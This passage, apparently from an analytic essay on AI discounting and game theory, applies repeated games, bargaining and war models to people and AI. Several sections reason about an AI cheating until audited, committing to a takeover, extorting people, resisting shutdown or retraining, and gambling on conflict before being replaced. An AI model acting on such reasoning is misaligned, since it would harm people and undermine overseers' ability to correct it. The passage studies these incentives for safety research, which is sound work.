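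These experiments compare finished models that differ in size, data and training methods all at once, so none of them tests whether a longer training horizon makes a model more patient. In EconEvals, the reasoning model o4-mini had almost the same fitted rate as the non-reasoning model GPT-4.1, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview, another reasoning model, had one of the highest rates. These results don't suggest that training models to reason changes their patience in a consistent direction, but the comparison is too rough to rule it out.

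A better experiment would train several copies of one model on the same tasks, varying only the discount factor or the episode length, and then compare the copies' patience on unrelated choices. The copies would also need something to gain or lose. For example, an agent could use part of its limited computing budget now for a small reward or save it for a larger reward in a later episode. If the copies trained on longer episodes saved more, that would be evidence that training horizons affect patience beyond the training tasks.

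### Relying on a future self

The shape of a model's discount curve matters as well as its steepness. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an advanced AI could have inconsistent time preferences. They point out that such an agent could not automatically trust its future self to carry out its plans, and would have to treat that self almost as another agent with different aims.

Suppose an agent discounts hyperbolically, giving a payoff *t* days away a weight of 1/(1 + t). It is considering a task that brings a loss of 6 on day 10 and a gain of 10 on day 11. Today the loss counts as 6/11 = 0.55 and the gain as 10/12 = 0.83, so the task seems worthwhile. On day 10 the loss will count in full and the gain as only 5, so the agent will refuse. If it can predict this, it has a reason to bind itself in advance, and would give up as much as 0.29 today to do so. It could hand the task to a program that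 it can't call back, or agree to a penalty of more than 1 for refusing. An exponential discounter would not need either, because it keeps to its plans.

Such an agent could commit itself in advance to cooperating with people, for example by leaving developers a deposit that it would lose if it broke an agreement. It could also commit itself to taking control from them by starting a takeover that would continue after it lost interest.

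Researchers can test for this inconsistency by offering the same pair of sums twice, once with the first sum available today and once with both dates pushed back by the same amount. EconEvals always offered the first sum immediately, so it can't detect the inconsistency. Tak and colleagues included choices with both dates in the future, such as one sum in two weeks or a larger one in four. But their fitted curve used only the gap between the dates, so it treated that choice like one between a sum today and a larger one in two weeks.

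Even a clear preference reversal would be hard to interpret in a language model. A person who changes their mind has lived through the wait, but a model that starts each conversation without memory of the last may have only notes of its earlier plan. Whether it carries out the plan could depend more on how far it treats those notes as reliable than on how it discounts the future.

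## How patience supports continued cooperation

Agents that expect to keep dealing with each other have a reason to behave well that strangers who meet once lack. Economists usually study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or betray. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both betray, each gets 1. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets 0. Betraying earns more whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players who meet once will both betray and get 1 each, though cooperating would have earned them 3 each.

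### The threshold for cooperation

Now suppose the same players meet every period without end, and each follows a strategy known as grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player betrays and then betraying for ever. A player that keeps cooperating gets 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) today. A player that betrays gets 5 now and 1 in every later period, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

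3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. The betrayer gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later period, and at δ = 1/2 the later periods have the same total weight as the present one. A bigger temptation raises the threshold: if the payoff for betraying a cooperator were 9 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 0.75.

This calculation assumes that each player is sure the other is playing grim trigger. A player that suspects the other will betray from the start must consider the risk of getting 0 in the first round. The last column of the table shows how likely the other player must be to play grim trigger, rather than always betray, for cooperating to be worthwhile.

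| δ | Value of cooperating | Value of betraying | Chance needed that the other will cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.7 | Cooperating never pays |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 300 | 104 | 0.5% |

Patience makes cooperation safer to try with a partner whose intentions are unknown, because a patient player risks one bad round for the chance of a long, beneficial relationship.

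Grim trigger is the harshest punishment available in this game, and milder ones require more patience. If the players respond to a betrayal by betraying each other for two rounds and then cooperating again, the betrayer gains 2 and loses 2δ + 2δ², so δ must be at least 0.62 to deter betrayal. A single round of punishment deters nobody with a δ below 1.

### The folk theorem and its conditions

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the folk theorem, a general result that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible and individually rational payoff in equilibrium (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*). In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone. A payoff is feasible if some mixture of the game's outcomes produces it, and individually rational if each player gets at least what it could secure for itself, which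 is 1 per round in this game.

Under the theorem, patience makes bad outcomes possible as well as good ones. Permanent mutual betrayal remains an equilibrium at every δ. If the players are patient enough, there is also an equilibrium in which people always cooperate and an AI betrays them every second round. The AI averages 4 per round and people average 1.5, which is still more than the 1 they would get by refusing to go along.

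The theorem also has conditions, and an AI could break each of them.

One condition for cooperation is that the other side notices a betrayal. Suppose an AI cheats and collects 5 in each of the *k* rounds before people discover it and start punishing it. The AI gains 2 per round until then and loses 2 per round afterwards, so honesty is better only if δ^k is at least 1/2. People therefore have to discover the cheating before the weight the AI gives to future payoffs has halved, which allows them six rounds at δ = 0.9 and 68 at δ = 0.99. A patient agent can be deterred by a much later audit than an impatient one, which needs close supervision. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, similarly stresses that how far cooperation can extend depends on the information people have and on which rewards and punishments are feasible.

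The players must also not know which round is the last. In a known last round, nobody can punish a betrayal, so both players betray. Both can foresee this, so the threat of future punishment doesn't deter betrayal in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Giving an AI's goal a fixed end date would stop its plans from conflicting over time, but it would also create a known last round. If an agent cares about nothing after 31 December, people who depend on its good behaviour should expect that behaviour to weaken as the date approaches. A published retirement date could have the same effect on a model that cared about nothing after its retirement.

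The remaining condition is that the betrayed side survives and can still punish the betrayer, which is easy to take for granted in a game between two shops.

### Dice and deadlines in the laboratory

Early experiments found that a higher chance of another round made people only slightly more cooperative, and sometimes not at all. But subjects in the best-known experiments played against an experimenter's fixed strategy, and their pay was not proportional to their points. Dal Bó corrected both faults in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005). He paired 390 students anonymously through computers, never matched the same two students twice, and paid them in proportion to their points. In half of the sessions, a four-sided die rolled after each round decided whether the pair played again. The chance of another round was 0, 1/2 or 3/4. This chance served as δ, since people have little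 reason to be impatient within an hour-long session.

After three matches of practice, students cooperated 9% of the time when there was no chance of another round, 27% when the chance was 1/2 and 37% when it was 3/4.

Longer games might encourage cooperation simply because they are longer. To test this, Dal Bó ran other sessions with a fixed number of rounds, equal to the average length of the dice games, and told the students how many there would be.

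| Average length | First-round cooperation, dice decide the end | First-round cooperation, known end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 9% | 10% |
| 2 rounds | 31% | 13% |
| 4 rounds | 46% | 35% |

Cooperation was higher when the end was uncertain. In the four-round games, it fell from 35% in the first round to 11% in the fourth, while in the dice games it was still 35% in the fourth round. The backward reasoning predicts no cooperation even in the first round of the four-round games, so a known end reduced cooperation but did not eliminate it immediately.

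Dal Bó also used two versions of the payoffs. In the first, a betrayer gained 35 points and then lost 30 a round, which puts the threshold at about 0.54. In the second, the gain was 25 points and the loss 30, for a threshold of about 0.45. With a 1/2 chance of another round, just below the first threshold and just above the second, both students cooperated in 3% of cases in the first version and 19% in the second. This is good evidence that people respond to the incentives in the theory, but most cases fell short of mutual cooperation even when the threshold was met.

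Dal Bó and Fréchette found the same pattern when they pooled 15 papers with 2,415 subjects. By their seventh repeated game, 49% of subjects cooperated in the first round where cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 14% where it was not. Beginners cooperate out of habit or hope, but with practice they learn when cooperating benefits them, so the chance of another round affects their choices more. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising this chance from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% among beginners, but from 20% to 81% among people playing their fifteenth game.

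The formula for the threshold assumes a trustworthy partner, so it leaves out the loss from being the only one to cooperate, but that loss strongly affected what subjects did. In two sets of experiments with the same 87.5% chance of another round, cooperation was very common where the loss was small and much rarer where it was about ten times as large. The theory accounts for this through the last column of the first table. If the 0 in that game were −199, so that a player lost a hundred times what a round of cooperation is worth when betrayed once, a player who thought its partner equally likely to cooperate or betray would need a δ of 0.99 before it risked cooperating. Between people and a powerful AI, the loss from a single betrayal could be that large or larger, and a δ comfortably above 1/2 would then not be reassuring.

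### Pricing algorithms that learn to punish

Trained agents can learn to cooperate in this way without instruction. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Two shops that undercut each other end up with low profits, so keeping prices high is cooperation between the shops, though customers pay more. The programs could see recent prices but could not communicate, and they started with no knowledge of the market.

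The pricing programs typically settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. When one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Collusion weakened as the number of shops rose but remained substantial with three or four.

The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each price after each recent history. After every move, the algorithm shifts the estimate towards the profit just earned plus δ times the best estimated value of the situation that follows. The discount factor δ determines how much a future price war counts in the program's choice. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, and two rounds of punishment after an undercut, keeping the price high is worth 30 at δ = 0.9 and undercutting is worth 28.6, so a program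 with accurate estimates keeps its price high. At δ = 0.5, the values are 6 and 6.5, so it undercuts. At δ = 0, only the immediate 5 and 3 count, so no threat of punishment can stop it from undercutting.

High prices alone do not prove that the programs have learned this. In an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, Q-learning programs also kept output low and prices high. The effect was even larger for programs that were short-sighted and had no memory of past moves, though such programs cannot punish anyone and have no reason to fear punishment. Calvano and colleagues suspect that these programs had failed to learn their best strategy. Similarly, some of Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agents cooperated with their own later selves at δ = 0. Cooperation by an agent with a low δ may therefore be a mistake that further training would remove, while cooperation that rests on punishment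 should survive as the agent improves.

The simulations took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, which few real relationships allow, although prices started to rise much earlier.

A language model can play such a game without further training if an experimenter states the payoffs and the chance of another round in the prompt. The answers are harder to interpret because, as with questions about money, the model may be repeating the lesson from its training data that cooperation pays in repeated games. Dal Bó's two versions of the payoffs suggest a stricter test. When the chance of another round is 1/2, a model repeating that lesson would give the same answer in both versions, while a model that weighs later rounds against the immediate gain should cooperate in only one.

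### Patience as bargaining power

The games so far fix what each side gets from cooperating. In practice the two sides would negotiate over it, and patience affects the result. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two sides take turns proposing how to split a sum, and each refusal delays the payment by one period. A proposer only has to make an offer worth as much to the other side as refusing and making its own proposal a period later.

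Suppose an AI negotiates with people over a sum of 1. Let *x* be the AI's share when it proposes and *y* the people's share when they propose. Then 1 − *x* = δ(people) × *y* and 1 − *y* = δ(AI) × *x*, which gives

*x* = (1 − δ(people)) / (1 − δ(AI) × δ(people))

If people have a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 and the AI proposes first, the AI gets 36% of the sum when its own δ is 0.8, 53% when it is 0.9 and 69% when it is 0.95. The more patient side does better because it loses less by waiting.

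A larger share of the joint payoff makes cooperation more attractive to the side that gets it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 6 between them each round. If the AI took 69% of that, it would get about 4.1 instead of 3, and the δ it needs to keep cooperating would fall from 0.5 to 0.22. But people would get only 1.9, and the δ they need would rise to 0.78. A very patient AI could bargain so well that people had little reason to keep the agreement. Their share cannot fall below 1, because they could get that much without cooperating.

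Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024), in *Patience Is Power*, tested the prediction with people. Measuring each person's patience is unreliable, so they created differences in it. All the bargaining took place in one session, but each refusal delayed one player's payment by a week and the other's by a month, and both players knew this. Players with the shorter delay won more, as the model predicts. The effect was small, less than 3.5% of the sum on average, because about half the opening proposals offered an equal split. When the experimenters added an extra week's delay to everyone's payments, so that nobody could be paid at once, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that much of the advantage came from a special dislike of losing an immediate payment, which exponential discounting does not include.

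It is unclear how far an AI would share the human attachment to equal splits. An AI trained on human text might copy it, but one without it might use its advantage to take a larger share than these players did.

### Threats that only a patient agent heeds

Patience can also make an agent easier to coerce. *Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a farmer and a sheriff. The sheriff first spends some wheat on the means of punishment and demands a payment. The farmer then plants, harvests and decides whether to pay. If the farmer refuses, the punishment comes one period after the payment was due, so a punishment that will cost the farmer 10 counts as 10δ at the time of the decision, where δ is the farmer's discount factor. A farmer with a δ of 0.9 will therefore pay up to 9 to avoid it, and one with a δ of 0.3 will pay at most 3.

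The sheriff can see how patient the farmer is and invests less in threatening an impatient one, which reduces the demand further. In one version of the model, halving the farmer's δ cuts the demand to a quarter. But an impatient farmer also plants less and harvests less. Levine and colleagues show that the smaller demand can more than make up for the smaller harvest, so natural selection keeps some impatient farmers in the population, while sheriffs evolve towards greater patience.

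In Rubinstein's model, by contrast, the patient side is stronger because it is willing to wait for a delayed reward. Patience affects the farmer differently because the delayed outcome is a punishment, which a patient farmer gives more weight.

Developers can more easily hold a patient AI to an agreement by threatening a later loss, such as forfeiting a deposit or future computing time. An AI that cared only about the next hour would ignore the same threat. But threats, like promises of later reward, work for anyone who can make them credible. A criminal who had stolen a copy of a patient AI could exploit its concern for its own future, and an AI able to do lasting damage could extort patient people.

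### Peace through repeated trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use this theory to argue for a change in the law. They consider an AI that is about as capable as people but has different goals, and they expect conflict by default. The company that owns such an AI has a strong reason to switch it off or reprogram it, because an AI whose goals overlapped 80% with the company's would be worth far more to it than one whose goals overlapped 40%. The AI can foresee this and has a reason to resist, which gives people a further reason to act quickly. In the baseline model, each side chooses once whether to attack the other or leave it alone. The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma above, multiplied by a thousand, so both sides attack.

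Salib and Goldstein reject two obvious remedies. Threatening the AI with legal penalties would do little to deter it, because it already expects to be shut down. A promise not to shut it down would not be credible, since people could break the promise as AIs became more capable, and keeping it would benefit the AI only at people's expense.

They propose instead to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might provide a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own ends. Each trade would leave both sides slightly better off and be small enough for a court to enforce. Over time, the expected gains from billions of trades could far exceed what either side would win by destroying the other. The argument depends on both sides being patient, because an AI that gave little weight to next year's trades would have little reason to protect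 them.

Continued cooperation also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think this could remain true for longer than many expect, even if AIs become better at every task. Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or 10 inspections in an hour, and a person can produce one of either. The AI gives up 10 designs for each inspection it does, while the person gives up only one, so both gain if the AI gives the person 5 designs for an inspection. But the AI might still gain more by taking the land and energy people use than by trading with them.

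Other advocates of property rights for AIs give the example of an AI that wants only paperclips. If it were about as capable as a person, theft or violence would risk getting it switched off, and then it could make no more paperclips. If it could earn money and buy paperclips legally, obeying the law would be the better plan. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that differing aims are not enough to explain war between rational states. War is costly, so some settlement would leave both sides better off than fighting, and states fight when they fail to reach one.

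### When one side can remove the other

Critics reply that an AI with property rights could still gain by secretly breaking the law. In one example, an AI could double its wealth by releasing a pandemic, with a 40% chance of getting caught. Even if it lost everything when caught, its expected wealth would rise by 20%. A settlement does not solve this. To negotiate, the AI would have to reveal its plan, and demanding payment not to release a pandemic is extortion. Others could then make the same demand.

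The critics' deeper objection is that the terms people could obtain from AIs would get steadily worse. A settlement reflects what each side could win by fighting, and as AIs grew stronger, they would lose less in a war and people would have less to offer them. Defenders answer that stronger AIs would also have less reason to attack, because people would no longer stand in their way. They add that today's AIs might support rules protecting weaker agents in case newer AIs overtake them. An AI has this reason only if it cares about that later time and expects to be around for it.

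Mutual dependence could support cooperation even without patience. In a variant of Salib and Goldstein's one-shot model, people run the power stations and data centres that an AI needs, and the AI runs much of the economy. The AI gets 4,000 if neither side attacks, 3,000 if it alone attacks and 500 if both do. Not attacking is the AI's best choice if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that people won't attack it. The AI's reason to cooperate would weaken once it could run the power stations itself.

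Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that courts could not enforce a contract in which people and AIs simply promised not to destroy each other. After a breach, there would be nobody left to sue. The folk theorem fails for the same reason. Players in the repeated game cooperate because a betrayer is punished with a payoff of 1 per round for ever afterwards, and someone has to survive to impose that punishment. If a successful attack leaves nobody to do so, the attacker's later payoffs depend on what it can do with the world alone, and a patient attacker gives those payoffs great weight too.

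## How patience makes a lasting victory worth fighting for

An attacker that permanently removes its rival escapes punishment and no longer has to spend resources on defence. Economists and political scientists who study war have modelled how much these benefits are worth to a patient side. In their models, two rivals can understand each other perfectly and agree on who would probably win, yet still fight because both care about the future.

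### The cost of staying armed

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, consider two rivals who compete for a prize in every period. They cannot sign a binding treaty to disarm, so each spends money on arms every period, even in peacetime. They can agree to divide each period's prize, on terms that reflect how well each would do in a fight. If they fight, part of that period's prize is destroyed and the winner takes the rest. The loser can never challenge the winner again, so the winner keeps the whole prize in every later period and spends nothing more on arms.

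Suppose the prize is 100, each side spends 30 on arms and a fight destroys 30. Rivals who will never meet again lose 30 between them by fighting and gain nothing. But if the rivalry continues, peace costs them 60 in arms in every later period. They have already paid for this period's arms, so a fight destroys 30 now and saves 60 in each period from the next one on. Those savings are worth 60δ + 60δ² + … = 60δ/(1 − δ) today. Fighting is better for the two sides taken together when

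60δ/(1 − δ) > 30

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 60δ > 30 − 30δ, so δ must be above 1/3. In general, the critical discount factor is D/(D + E), where D is what a fight destroys and E is what the two rivals together spend on arms each period.

The table shows what each of two equally strong rivals can expect, after paying for its arms.

| δ | Value of settling | Value of fighting |
|---|---|---|
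| 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 1/3 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 455 |

The odds of winning do not appear in the formula because whatever the winner gains of the prize, the loser gives up, so a fight adds value only by ending the spending on arms. Above the critical δ, a bribe cannot keep the peace, because armed peace leaves the two sides less to share than they expect from a fight, and no division of it satisfies both. If arms cost each side only 1 per period, the critical δ would rise to 0.94, and if they cost nothing, fighting would never be worthwhile.

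Both rivals would do better still by disarming. Each would then get 50 per period, worth 200 at δ = 0.75, compared with 155 from fighting. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation could sustain such an arrangement, but here a side that secretly rearmed could win outright, and the loser could not retaliate. McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, an earlier draft of the paper, allow that disarmament might sometimes be possible in settings like this one. They expect it to exist alongside an equilibrium in which the rivals fight, and they think fighting is likelier because its strategies are simpler. They also think patience could help, because patient rivals have more reason to pay for courts or other institutions that could enforce an arms treaty.

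The result also holds when the rivalry lasts a limited number of periods, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas had already shown in a 2000 model. With the numbers above and only one period left after this one, a fight destroys 30 and saves 60δ, so fighting is worthwhile when δ is above 0.5. A known last round undermines cooperation between repeat players, but it does not remove this reason to fight.

### Patient rivals arm more

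McBride and Skaperdas also let the rivals choose how much to spend on arms. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, each spends a quarter of what the winner would get, counting all the later periods. With a prize of 100 per period, 30 of which is destroyed in the period when they fight, each side spends 30 at δ = 1/3, 42.5 at δ = 0.5 and 92.5 at δ = 0.75. Two rivals with a δ of 0.75 would therefore have to spend a total of 185 in every period of peace to share a prize of 100. Patience encourages fighting both by giving future arms spending more weight and by making it larger.

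The rivals also spend less when extra arms improve their odds less. If spending twice as much as the other side gave a 59% chance of winning instead of 67%, the rivals would halve their spending at any given δ, and the critical δ would rise from 0.33 to 0.44.

Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, found similar effects in an earlier model. Rivals waste more when they value the future more, conflict is more effective, they start with more resources, or those resources can grow faster. Growth has much the same effect as patience. If a prize grows by 5% per period, an agent with a δ of 0.9 values it as an agent with a δ of 0.945 would value a constant prize, and its effective horizon lengthens from 10 periods to 18. But the rivals in this model cannot settle, so the results are evidence of how much patient rivals waste on conflict, but little evidence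 of whether they would choose conflict over peace.

### Choosing between a split and a coin flip

McBride and Skaperdas tested their prediction on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, using the payoffs in the table above. Computers paired the students anonymously, and the instructions avoided any language about war. In each match, a student chose either to "split" the prize or to "flip" for it. If both split, each got 20 points in that round and every later one. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner got 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later round, while the loser lost 30 in the first round and got nothing after that. The chance of another round, which served as δ, was 0, 0.5 or 0.75, the same values Dal Bó had used.

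| Chance of another round | Choices to fight | Pairs in which both settled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 66% | 8% |

In this experiment, students fought more as the chance of another round rose, whereas students in Dal Bó's experiments cooperated more. Peace was also fragile because either person could end it alone. When the chance of another round was 0.75, students chose to settle a third of the time, but only one pair in twelve stayed at peace.

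The difference in how often students fought at a 0.5 and a 0.75 chance of another round was not statistically significant, although the expected gain from fighting rose from 15 points to 75. The theory predicts that everyone will fight at both values, since both are above 1/3, but about a third of choices were not to fight. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that some students disliked the risk. The order of the matches may also have mattered. In the one session where the chance of another round only increased, fighting rose from 51% at 0.5 to 73% at 0.75. Of the 72 students, 39 fought more often at both of the higher values than at 0, five never fought and three always did.

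This is good evidence that people understand the incentive and respond to it, but the experimenters built the incentive into the game. The students could not disarm, negotiate over shares or change their minds after the first round. The experiment does not show how often real rivals face such payoffs, and for that McBride and Skaperdas rely on history. Civil wars since 1945 have lasted more than seven years on average, long enough for each side to discover how strong the other is. McBride and Skaperdas think a gamble on lasting advantage helps to explain why such wars continue.

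### Fighting before the balance shifts

Two rivals may fight if one expects to become weaker, even if keeping the peace takes no resources. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gives two main reasons why rational states might fight even though some settlement would leave both better off. They may hide or exaggerate their strength, or they may be unable to commit to a deal that both would prefer to war.

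In his model of the second problem, two states divide a resource worth 1 in every period. In each period, the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state accepts it or goes to war. A war costs each side a fixed amount once, and the winner keeps the whole resource from then on. The rising state would win a war now with probability p₁, and from the next period on with a higher probability, p₂.

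Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), works through an example in which the rising state's chance of winning a war is p₁ = 0.3 in the first period and p₂ = 0.7 afterwards, and a war costs each side 0.2. Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.7. From the second period on, the declining state could expect 0.3/(1 − 0.7) − 0.2 = 0.8 from a war, which is equivalent to 0.24 per period, so the rising state will offer it exactly that. In the first period, the declining state still has a 70% chance of winning, so a war is worth 0.7/(1 − 0.7) − 0.2 = 2.13. The most it could get from peace is the whole resource now and 0.24 in each later period, which is worth only 1.56, so it goes to war whatever the first offer is.

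At δ = 0.3, the same calculation gives 0.8 for war and up to 1.07 for peace. The declining state accepts any first offer of 0.73 or more. The general condition for war is

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is the declining state's cost of war. At δ = 0.3, the left side is −0.09 and the right side is 0.098, so there is no war. At δ = 0.7, the left side is 0.19 and the right side is 0.018, so there is. With these odds and costs, the switch comes at δ = 0.5.

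As δ approaches 1, the right side shrinks towards zero and the left side approaches p₂ − p₁. A patient enough state will therefore go to war over any permanent loss of strength, however small. If its chance of winning were about to fall from 70% to 68%, it would fight at any δ above about 0.94.

Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the other is stronger, not because it expects the other to attack later. His example is the war over Kuwait. Iraq would never have invaded the United States, but it could have become powerful enough in the oil market to extract large concessions.

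The rising state would also do better in peace, so it has good reason to prevent the war. In the example with δ = 0.7, it would need to give the declining state 1.57 in the first period, but the resource yields only 1. The declining state can't rely on a promise to make up the rest later, because by then the rising state will be strong enough to break it. If the rising state could borrow against its future share and pay the whole sum at once, both sides would prefer peace. The two explanations differ here, as McBride and Skaperdas note. A large enough payment in advance can prevent a war over shifting power, but no payment can prevent a war fought to end an arms race.

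As another remedy, Fearon suggests that the rising state could give up some of the sources of its new strength. In earlier centuries of European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too, and Fearon reads this custom as a way to remove the reason for a preventive war.

### Rejected offers in Tingley's experiment

Tingley ran the same game with paid students. The chance of another period was 0.3 for one group of 36 and 0.7 for another. Each student played 11 different opponents, and then Tingley repeated the whole experiment. The table shows the share of first-period offers that students rejected in the second run. Rejecting an offer meant paying 0.2 to gamble on winning everything.

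| First-period offers | Rejected, chance 0.3 | Rejected, chance 0.7 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All offers | 51% | 63% | 0.08 |
| Offers of 0.7 or more | 35% | 61% | below 0.01 |

The overall difference is weak evidence. A p-value of 0.08 is above the usual 0.05 threshold, even though Tingley used a one-sided test, which is easier to pass. In the first run, the two groups rejected almost the same share of offers, and the p-value for both runs combined was 0.24.

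The average offers help to explain this. At the lower chance of continuing, the theory predicts an offer of 0.73, but the average was only 0.56 in the first run and 0.63 in the second. An offer below 0.73 was worth rejecting at either chance of continuing, so both groups had good reason to refuse low offers. Looking only at generous offers removes most of these cases, so the second row of the table is the better test of the theory. That comparison is still imperfect, because the proposers chose their offers and the two groups chose differently.

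The students were still far from the theory's prediction that they would reject every offer at the higher chance of continuing. They accepted more than a third. With practice they moved closer to the theory, as the participants in Dal Bó's experiments did, but this time that meant more conflict.

### Who is declining, people or the AI?

In Fearon's model, the side that expects to weaken has a reason to attack. If each generation of AI is more capable than the last, people as a whole are the declining side. Patient people would then have a reason to restrict or shut down AIs while they still can, and the AIs could not make a binding promise to be generous later. The company in Salib and Goldstein's model is in a similar position, since it has reason to reprogram its AI quickly.

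A particular AI model may be in the opposite position. Its abilities change little after training, while its developers improve their monitoring and train its successors. If it is likely to be replaced and doesn't care what its successors achieve, its best chance of success may be now, and patience makes it more willing to gamble. If it regards later models as continuing its own projects, it is on the rising side, and a patient agent loses little by waiting. Which case applies to a real model depends on what it counts as itself, which is as unsettled here as it was for reward-seekers.

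Neither side can easily make a binding promise. Developers cannot prove that they will never retrain a model, and a model cannot prove what it will do once it is stronger. Fearon's remedy suggests that AIs, or the companies that own them, could make peace easier by accepting verifiable limits on computing power. Concessions that increase an AI's power could make peace harder. Powell (2006) finds the same commitment problem in preventive wars, surprise attacks and bargaining over things that affect future power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. Giving an AI control of power stations in return for good behaviour would also be a bargain over something that affects future power.

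States can face the same problem with each other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, argues that Fearon's two explanations, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence.

### The advantage of striking first

Who attacks first can matter as much as the trend. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not help them, because the victim cannot retaliate.

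Suppose each of two states wins a war 55% of the time if it strikes first and 45% if the other does, and a war costs each of them 0.2. In a single dispute over a resource worth 1, a state will keep the peace for any share above 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35, so an equal split satisfies both. If the winner also keeps the resource in every later period, the war still costs each state 0.2 only once, which is equivalent to 0.2 × (1 − δ) per period, where δ is the discount factor. At δ = 0.9, that is 0.02, so each state needs a share of at least 0.53. No division can give both states that much, so none keeps the peace. The same is true at any δ above 0.75.

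Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out peace. He finds no sign that European leaders considered war unavoidable for that reason even in July 1914, when they thought the advantage of attacking first was large. They had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such advantages mostly reduce the range of deals both sides would accept, which strengthens other causes of war.

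### Holding out for better terms

Patience can also delay an agreement that both sides would keep. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models two states that must first choose between two treaties and then decide whether to honour the one they chose. The second stage is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where patience helps as usual by making more treaties worth keeping. In the first stage, each state prefers a different treaty and can hold out in the hope that the other will concede.

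A patient state has two reasons to hold out longer. The better treaty will benefit it for many years that it cares about, and conceding next year is almost as good as conceding now. Unless one side concedes immediately, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x and y are the first state's shares under the two treaties, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without an agreement, and r is the discount rate. Suppose one treaty gives the first state 60% of the benefits and the other gives it 40%, and each state loses 0.5 a year until they agree. The expected delay is then about 1.1 years at a discount rate of 10% and about 11 years at 1%.

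The longer delay is no worse for the states themselves, who lose a fifth of the value of an immediate agreement at either rate, because patient states mind each lost year less. But anyone else who suffers from the dispute endures it for ten times as long. Fearon suggests that this hard bargaining explains the early Cold War arms race better than earlier theories of cooperation do, though he concedes that it is difficult to measure how much leaders value the future. He also allows the states only two treaties, while real negotiators can usually divide the issue in many more ways.

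In Rubinstein's model, a patient bargainer wins a larger share and the two sides agree immediately. If Fearon's model is closer to the truth, two patient parties might go years without an agreement, even though their patience would have helped them keep one. Meanwhile, they would still be paying for arms, and the balance of power between them might shift.

### Equal rivals, known odds and final victory

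McBride and Skaperdas make their rivals identical. If the two sides can negotiate their shares, unequal strength changes the terms of peace but leaves the critical δ at 1/3. But in the experiment, the shares were fixed. With an equal split, a side that won nine fights in ten would fight even at δ = 0, because it would expect 33 points from a fight and only 20 from settling.

The assumption that both sides know the odds has more effect. If each side believed it had a 60% chance of winning, the critical δ would fall from 1/3 to 1/6. If each believed it had only a 45% chance, the critical δ would rise to about 0.43. Rivals who underestimate their chances can therefore stay at peace at values of δ where better-informed rivals would fight. Risk aversion would also raise the critical δ, because the calculation counts an even chance of 100 as worth exactly 50, and a risk-averse agent would value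 it at less.

The most important assumption is that victory is complete and permanent. McBride and Skaperdas report that their main results still hold if a side drops out only after losing a series of smaller battles. A victor that still had to guard against someone else would gain less. If it had to spend 20 per period on arms after winning, the savings would fall from 60 to 40 and the critical δ would rise to 0.43. If it had to spend 60, fighting would never be worthwhile.

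Permanence matters most to very patient rivals. When victory lasts for ever, the savings on arms grow without limit as δ approaches 1, so a fight is worthwhile however much it destroys, if the rivals are patient enough. A fight that destroyed 3,000, the whole prize for 30 periods, would be worthwhile at any δ above 0.98. But victory might not last. If there is a 20% chance in each period after the first that a new rival appears and restarts the arms race, the savings from one victory can never exceed 300, however patient the victor is, so a fight that destroyed more than that would never be worthwhile.

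## Discounting and power-seeking in reinforcement learning agents

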